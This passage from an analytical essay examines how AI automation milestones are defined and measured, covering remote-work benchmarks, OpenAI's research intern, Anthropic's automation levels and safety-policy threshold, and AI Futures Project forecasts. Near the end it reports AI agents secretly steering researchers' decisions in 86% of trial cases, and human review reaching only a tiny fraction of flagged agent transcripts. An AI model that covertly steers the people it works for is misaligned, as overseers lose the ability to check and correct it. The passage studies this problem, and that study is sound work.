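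Kokotajlo's ordering gives a reason to use the remote-work milestone when forecasting the main risks. If an AI that can do remote work can also do original research, it may become dangerous before robots can do physical jobs such as plumbing. The date for remote work would then be more useful to a government or company deciding when its precautions must be ready. The argument is weaker for economic forecasts, since much of the economy is physical. It also depends on his guess that AI could overpower humanity while still relying on people for physical work. He offered little evidence for that guess.

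### Jobs, tasks and the last few per cent

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% cuts the share that AI can't do by a factor of ten. Suppose a worker's job takes 100 hours and AI automates 90 of them. If the remaining ten hours still need a person, that person can do at most ten times as much work as before. If AI automates 99 hours, the limit rises to a hundred times. At 90%, people might still be in great demand for the part that AI can't do.

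It also matters whether the percentage refers to jobs or tasks. The dialogue's question was about jobs, but Kokotajlo restated it in terms of tasks when he listed his four milestones. Suppose every remote job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do 99% of all the tasks. The tasks it can't do might all fall in 1% of jobs, so that AI could do the other 99% of jobs from start to finish. Or they might be spread out, one to a job, in which case 20% of jobs would still need a person. If AI could do only 90% of the tasks, every job might still need someone.

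Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar adjustment when it estimated AI's effect on productivity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company first calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. It lowered this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for Claude's failures, and then to between 0.6 and 0.8 after accounting for tasks that are essential to a job but that AI can't speed up.

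A job may also include work that nobody would list as a task, such as knowing which problem to work on next. A survey of about 9,700 Claude users, described in The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, provides weak evidence of this. Workers with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than first-year workers did, by about 10 percentage points. Experienced people may simply have harder tasks, or be better at noticing what AI gets wrong.

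### Automatable work that people still do

Cotra said in the dialogue that her estimate was for when replacements for remote workers would exist, even if employers had not adopted them everywhere. The milestone is therefore about what AI can do, and it could be met without high unemployment. This also makes it hard to check, because people can argue that AI could do a job long before, or long after, an employer tries it.

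Figures on what AI "could" do need careful reading for the same reason. *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* (Romero, 2026) discusses a chart in which Anthropic compares theoretical and observed uses of AI. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could theoretically handle 94% of tasks, but Anthropic's usage data covered only 33%. In law, the figures were nearly 90% and just over 20%. Anthropic expects actual use to grow to the theoretical level. Romero suggests that the gap may instead reflect limits on what AI can do.

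The chart can't show which of these explanations is right. A task counts as theoretically possible if a language model could make it at least twice as fast, which is a much weaker condition than the model doing the task without a person. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean that computer work is five points away from the 99% milestone.

### Testing AI on remote projects

The most direct measurement of remote work is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's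 work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. Some of the improvement may come from the software around the models, since the newer models also had stronger tools for working as agents. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

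A sixfold increase in about eight months is fast, but AI still failed on about 84% of the projects. Developers would have to halve that failure rate about three times to reach a 90% success rate, then slightly more than three further times to reach 99%. If the failure rate halved at a steady pace, choosing 99% instead of 90% as the milestone would roughly double the forecast time from Fable 5's score.

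Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't establish that AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and they expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. In a permanent job, someone has to work out what the client or company needs before there is a project to hand over.

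### Who expects AI to do their own job

For *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American workers how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. On average, the staff expected 75% and American workers expected 28%. Over half of the staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

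This milestone is weaker than Habryka's in that it covers 80% of a person's work rather than 99% of jobs, but it also includes physical work. People answered about their own jobs, which differ between the groups. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, notes that American workers do more physical and service work than Anthropic's staff. The American workers in trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to do the least.

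The mix of jobs explains only part of the difference. American workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the survey. Among those who regularly used AI, the figure was 40%. The gap between Anthropic's staff and this last group is 35 percentage points, compared with 47 for all workers. The comparison is rough because a civil engineer's job is not much like training language models.

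The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each thought that a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of Americans. So the gap seems to come mostly from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

Anthropic's staff may know things about AI that other people don't, because they have generous budgets for using it and often try models before release. They also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations of AI, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join it. The survey can't show how much each of these factors affects their answers.

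The staff didn't expect people to lose work as soon as AI could do it. In the same survey, 95% of them expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year. But most expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030. Their answers implied median economic growth of 17.1% in that year, compared with 5.4% for the public. That would be extraordinary, but it is still below the 20–30% that Davidson gave as Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, even though the staff expected AI to be able to do three-quarters of their own work by then.

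## Automated AI research as AI companies define and measure it

When Cotra lowered her threshold for transformative AI, she chose the automation of most AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted similar targets and begun to publish measurements of their progress. AI research is a small part of remote work, but forecasters watch it closely because AI that speeds up AI research could make later milestones arrive sooner. The companies have unusual control over this milestone, since they choose its wording, do the research and measure the result.

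### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company to have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

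We can compare this definition with two earlier accounts of the goal to see whether the standard changed: Heaven's (2026) *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, in MIT Technology Review, and *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, from the trade site AI Productivity.

| Account | What the intern does | Length of task | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
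| October 2025 goal, in eWeek | Assists with research at an intern's level | Not given | An "assistant" |
| October 2025 goal, in AI Productivity | Runs experiments, analyses data, makes small discoveries | Not given | Works autonomously |
| March 2026, in Heaven | Research tasks | A few days | "Autonomous" |
| September 2026, OpenAI's definition | Well-defined research tasks | Includes some of a few days | Under human direction |

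Heaven gave the same task length six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't shorten the tasks to meet its deadline. The requirement for independence does look weaker than in two of the earlier accounts, and the September definition doesn't require discoveries. But those accounts are journalists' descriptions, and an intern normally works under someone's direction, so the case that OpenAI redefined the intern is weak. It would be stronger if OpenAI itself had promised in 2025 that the intern would work alone.

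More importantly, the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A system that finishes one such task in ten and a system that finishes nine in ten both "can" carry them out in some sense. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Because OpenAI fixed no success rate in advance, nobody outside the company had a threshold for disputing that result.

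### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In the six months before its September report, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks still count under the September definition because the agents were working under human direction, but most of them would not count if the goal had been an autonomous intern.

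*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November update, gives figures for unaided work. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Even the longest of these tasks take a person no more than one working day, whereas the definition mentions a few days. We can roughly guess the success rate on tasks of a few days by assuming that each doubling of length cuts the rate by the same proportion. In October, the last doubling measured cut it by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. Two more such cuts would leave about 20% for tasks of two to four working days. The same calculation for March gives about 4%. The real rates could be quite different, but these guesses suggest that the agents improved a great deal and would still fail at most tasks of the length in the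 definition without human help.

Success also varied with the type of work. The agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run and serve models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. A milestone that requires AI to automate "most" research tasks could therefore come early or late depending on how the forecaster divides up the work.

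The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) that OpenAI warned part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may learn what the agents are good at and give them more of it, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents, or they may come to trust the agents with harder tasks, which would lower it.

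Most of the important ideas still came from people. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

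On the other hand, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. By that comparison, the agents are already more useful than an intern, though they do a different job.

### The automated researcher of 2028

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, the company described it as a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In the spring, AI Productivity had described the same target as a fully autonomous researcher.

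The fully autonomous researcher is the stricter milestone, since a system that can work alone could presumably also work under supervision, but the reverse may not hold. A forecaster should therefore give it a lower probability of arriving by March 2028. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out a system much like a better intern, which proposes and runs experiments while people choose the research programme and decide what to do with the results. The company hasn't published a task length or success rate for the researcher, so in 2028 it will again be able to decide what counts as one.

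The September announcement refers repeatedly to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. In a related complaint, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) said he thought RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI has not said that it is replacing AGI with RSI. However, a company can announce progress on research automation every few months, which is harder with a milestone as broad as AGI.

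### Anthropic's six automation levels

Anthropic measures how much of the work AI does, using a scale that researchers at Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explain the scale and collect Anthropic's results. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. AL1 and AL2 cover smaller degrees of help. The next two levels need exact definitions because most of Anthropic's claims depend on them:

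- AL3, "AI collaborates": agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together.
- AL4, "AI leads": agents complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the output.

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so nearly two-thirds must have been at AL3, the level just below "leads". Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

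The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition of AL4 requires. Leading a research project ordinarily includes deciding what it is for, but at AL4 a person decides that when making the request, and keeps the right to correct and reject the work.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, a September post by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, that it also used its own models to make the ratings. Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 requires judging how closely somebody directed the work, and a model might judge that generously when the work is Claude's. If the rating models were consistently too generous, the true share in August might be 15% rather than 26%, but it would still have risen steeply. A bias that changed as Anthropic updated the rating models would be more serious because it could distort the trend.

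The trend is a poor guide to dates. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, starting from 1%, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd. He has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly near-full automation by the end of that year. But extrapolating the AL4 figures can't give a date for full automation, which means AL5, because people would still be supervising all of the work even if Claude led 100% of it.

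### Six measures of one company

Anthropic has reached some milestones for automated research and hardly started on others, depending on which measure we use.

| Measure | Figure | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | November |
| Research work at "AI collaborates" or above | Over 90% | August |
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August |
| Categories of work in which Claude is fully autonomous | None | August |
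| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with AI | About 12 times | October |
| Pace at which the models improve | About 2 times | October |

The last two figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

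Claude could write nearly all the code without making research ten times faster. Suppose writing code once took 40% of the time in a research project, and Claude eliminates nine-tenths of that. The project still takes 64% as long as before, so it goes about 1.6 times faster. The remaining work then limits the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic when Claude's share of the code was lower. Pistillo and colleagues quote a later finding by Anthropic that Claude's sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Experiments also need computing power, which faster programming doesn't supply.

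The staff's estimates come from informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 is an average for people using the company's most capable internal model, double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company.

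An OpenAI survey suggests a much smaller effect. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with the agents get as much done as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, and the true effect would be larger if staff imagined falling back on older agents rather than none. Even so, 1.7 is far below 12, perhaps because people answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up.

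There is no agreed way to convert a worker's productivity into a company's rate of progress. After staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an effect roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that progress would double if AI made researchers' work go about five times faster. A twelvefold gain would therefore more than double progress by Redwood's conversion but not be enough to double it by Anthropic's.

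METR's estimate of the overall pace relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and METR's is higher because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But it cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

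OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between the use of AI and its results. Its agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. OpenAI's internal version of the same index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole industry since late 2024. The two estimates cover overlapping periods and different sets of models. New methods also take months to reach a finished model, so some of the agents' contribution may not have shown up yet.

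### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a research-automation milestone, one of several abilities that would require stronger safeguards. When the company first published the policy in September 2023, it promised to define each new safety level, and the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, by the time its models reached the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a revision in October 2024 changed this system. By May 2025, the policy had thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests.

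As of spring 2025, an AI would cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or if it caused too much acceleration in the scaling of AI, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The definition Anthropic cited in November 2026, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", corresponds to the second criterion.

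A company could meet either of these conditions without meeting the other. It could automate its most junior researchers and speed up very little, because senior staff would still have to make the hard decisions. It could also double its pace while every researcher kept their job. The evidence from Anthropic looks more like the second case. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, rather than by contributing fully autonomously. So someone watching for an automated junior researcher would conclude in November 2026 that the milestone was still ahead, while someone watching the pace might conclude that it had passed.

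Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 made an argument about the danger from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR also thought the survey of staff provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

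On 2 November, Anthropic announced that it might soon meet the current definition. Pistillo and colleagues found the statement in an amendment to the registration document for the company's stock-market listing. METR published its assessment three days later. Cotra, who now works at METR, then wrote that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

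METR's estimates are consistent with either view. Suppose "dramatic" means a doubling of the pace of overall progress, the yardstick Anthropic used when it discussed Mythos. METR's central estimate is about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. But METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.8 times the old one, just under a doubling. The phrase "attributable to AI" makes the threshold stricter and harder to check, since someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

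Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The company has conflicting incentives, since investors may like to hear that AI is accelerating its research, but declaring the threshold crossed would invite questions about whether its safeguards are strong enough.

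### Checks from outside the companies

METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, and it doesn't accept payment for such work. But Anthropic could redact anything in the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research in general depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

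Outsiders can test for themselves whether AI can do research. Kirgis and colleagues did so in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged both results and rejected them. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

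Two papers are far too few to give a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the study tests whether an expert would accept the result, which the companies' measures mostly leave out. Claude could write all the code for a project and earn a rating of "leads" while producing a result that an expert would reject. OpenAI's staff likewise think they are still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, although one said he was not at all sure that his advantage in choosing ideas would last.

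### Handing over the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose a stricter milestone than either company's. They define "complete handoff" as the point when AI agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. They divide the process into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. By their account, the companies have nearly handed over the work itself and are rapidly handing over review, but people still set the overall direction and make the important decisions about training and release.

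That account doesn't fit the summary at the front of their report, where they interpret the rise to 26% as "meaning that important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions" are increasingly passing to AI. The definition of "leads" doesn't imply this, since it leaves approval with people. Reading the figure this way replaces what was measured with a stronger claim, the kind of substitution that critics find in forecasts of short timelines.

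Their date has a similar problem. They write that the companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, and they cite two sources. The first is OpenAI's September announcement, but OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a researcher that works under human supervision, which by definition is not complete handoff. The second is a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who did forecast something close to their milestone, an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave it about a 30% chance by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is one person's forecast, and it leaves roughly a 40% chance that the milestone is reached later, if at all.

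They have better evidence that human supervision may constrain agents less than the term suggests. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people used AI agents to help with research decisions, and in 86% of cases they chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the option anyway. But if people approve nearly everything an agent proposes, the practical difference between AL4 and AL5 could shrink while the company's ratings stay the same. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing how well people check agents' work by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject.

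## The gap between automated research and general human-level AI

An AI company could hand all its research over to agents and still have no AI that could teach a class or run a hospital's accounts. Many forecasters nevertheless treat the automation of AI research as the milestone to watch, because they expect stricter ones to follow soon after. Their argument has three premises:

- Automating AI research makes AI progress faster.
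- The speed-up sustains itself, because better AI systems do better research.
- The gains carry over from coding and research to other work.

If all three premises hold, general human-level AI should arrive within a few years of automated research, and forecasters have good reason to focus on the weaker milestone. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all three hold at about 51%. If the argument fails, general AI could still come soon, but the date of automated research would be a poor guide to when.

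### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has worked out this argument in detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host asks Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, why superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. Lifland asks which milestone the host means, because the answer depends on it. He recalls, with some hesitation, that when they began writing, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AGI and may have been 2030 for superintelligence.

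The AI Futures Project now mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of more precise milestones. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). "Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | Definition | How the model measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff" | Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it matches what the human coders could do without AI |
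| Superhuman AI researcher | Automates AI research, making human researchers obsolete | An automated coder whose research taste matches a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Same limits on computing power |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can automate 95% of American remote jobs |
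| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | Automates the same share of jobs at that higher level |

The definition of the automated coder sounds stricter than the model's measure of it. Suppose a company's human coders could finish 100 projects a year without AI, its AI could finish 110 without them, and the two together could finish 150. The AI would count as an automated coder, but the company would lose more than a quarter of its output if it fired its human coders. Under the group's later wording, which fits the measure better, an AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

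TED-AI has a similar problem. Its definition requires the ability of a top expert, but an AI can automate most jobs by doing them as well as the people who hold them now. The 95% threshold is also lower than the 99% in Habryka's question about remote jobs. No milestone in the series requires physical work, so a forecaster who thinks human-level AI must also be able to do physical jobs, such as plumbing, has to add a further lag.

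### The latest dates and lags

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these medians for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, said their timelines had become slightly shorter. Medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

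He also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three. His model produced lower figures, 26% and 43%, which he raised mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo said his view of these lags was much the same, after allowing for his different settings, but that he trusted the model's estimates of them less than its date for the automated coder.

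Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with Kokotajlo, report that his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about half a year after his April median for the automated coder. In April, the medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half, roughly as much as those for the automated coder, so the lag between the two hardly changed.

Other forecasters expect a longer lag. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said his forecasts were close to Lifland's for both milestones, but that he expected the automated coder sooner and TED-AI later.

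### A lower bar or a new estimate?

One of Kokotajlo's reasons for the April change seems to be that he lowered a threshold. His model estimates when the automated coder will arrive using METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. In April he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

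This changes Kokotajlo's estimate but not the definition of the milestone. The automated coder is still an AI that a company would choose over its human engineers, and the task length is his guess about which test result will accompany it. If AI reached the one-year horizon and companies still preferred their engineers, the automated coder would not have arrived, and his guess would have been too low. He would be redefining the milestone if he then declared it met because AI had reached the one-year horizon.

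The cut from three years to one also explains only part of the shift in Kokotajlo's median. It removes about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, which at four months per doubling shortens the forecast by a little over six months, but his median moved by about a year and a half. The effect is probably smaller in his model, where later doublings tend to come faster. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update mentions no such cut for him. Both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, after METR revised its measurements and new models continued the faster trend.

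Critics still have reason to distrust a setting that a forecaster can cut by two-thirds after seeing one impressive model. In December, Kokotajlo himself wondered whether AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa complains that another setting, for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

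By August, the group doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the automated coder. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

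With this method, the threshold matters less than the current uplift. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 would delay the date by only three or four months. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR considers biased downwards, would delay it by about a year. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

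The group has made two other changes that come closer to redefinition. Its headline milestone was originally the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company in which every coder was as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. In December 2025, the group explained in a footnote that it had replaced this milestone with the automated coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. It still compared its old and new models on the superhuman coder, so the switch didn't make the new forecast look earlier. The new model's date was about three to five years later.

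Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. A year later, his median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was mid-2028. His date for the superhuman coder must therefore have moved later, even though the similar dates make his forecast seem unchanged.

The other change came in August, when the group made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new dates are earlier than the dates the same forecasters should give for the actual world, unless they think a slowdown is impossible.

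### How much faster automation makes research

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is good evidence that automation speeds up AI progress. It is less clear how far the speed-up can go, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which in his model would make human labour go between 1.33 and 2 times as far. At 99%, it would go 100 times as far. But research output in the model depends on labour and computing power, each raised to an exponent, and the exponent for labour is small. If it is 0.25, which is within his range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 3.2 when computing power stays the same.

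Computing power probably won't stay constant, and Kwa assumes it will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. His median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is 2032, and in most of his simulations research output grows at least 300-fold by 2035. He reaches these results without assuming that AI will ever automate the last few tasks. However, he calls the settings educated guesses and says the exercise took about 15 hours.

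The AI Futures Project also found its forecast dates sensitive to this premise. When it rebuilt its model in 2025, the dates moved five years later. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, but that much uncertainty remains.

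Chan and colleagues begin by estimating the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, AI used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

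This workforce would improve the software, which would make the workforce larger or better. But improvements also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation in which *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Under full automation, they assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if it is 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

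Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

The evidence for this is weak. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, so the data are compatible with progress slowing down. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low.

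The AI Futures Project's own model only partly supports this premise. In the median case with Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if AI improved only through better research taste, though the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland still thinks superintelligence will probably follow the automated coder within three years, because he expects computing power to keep growing and automation to spread to hardware. So the lag gets longer if software alone can't sustain the speed-up, but it doesn't have to last decades.

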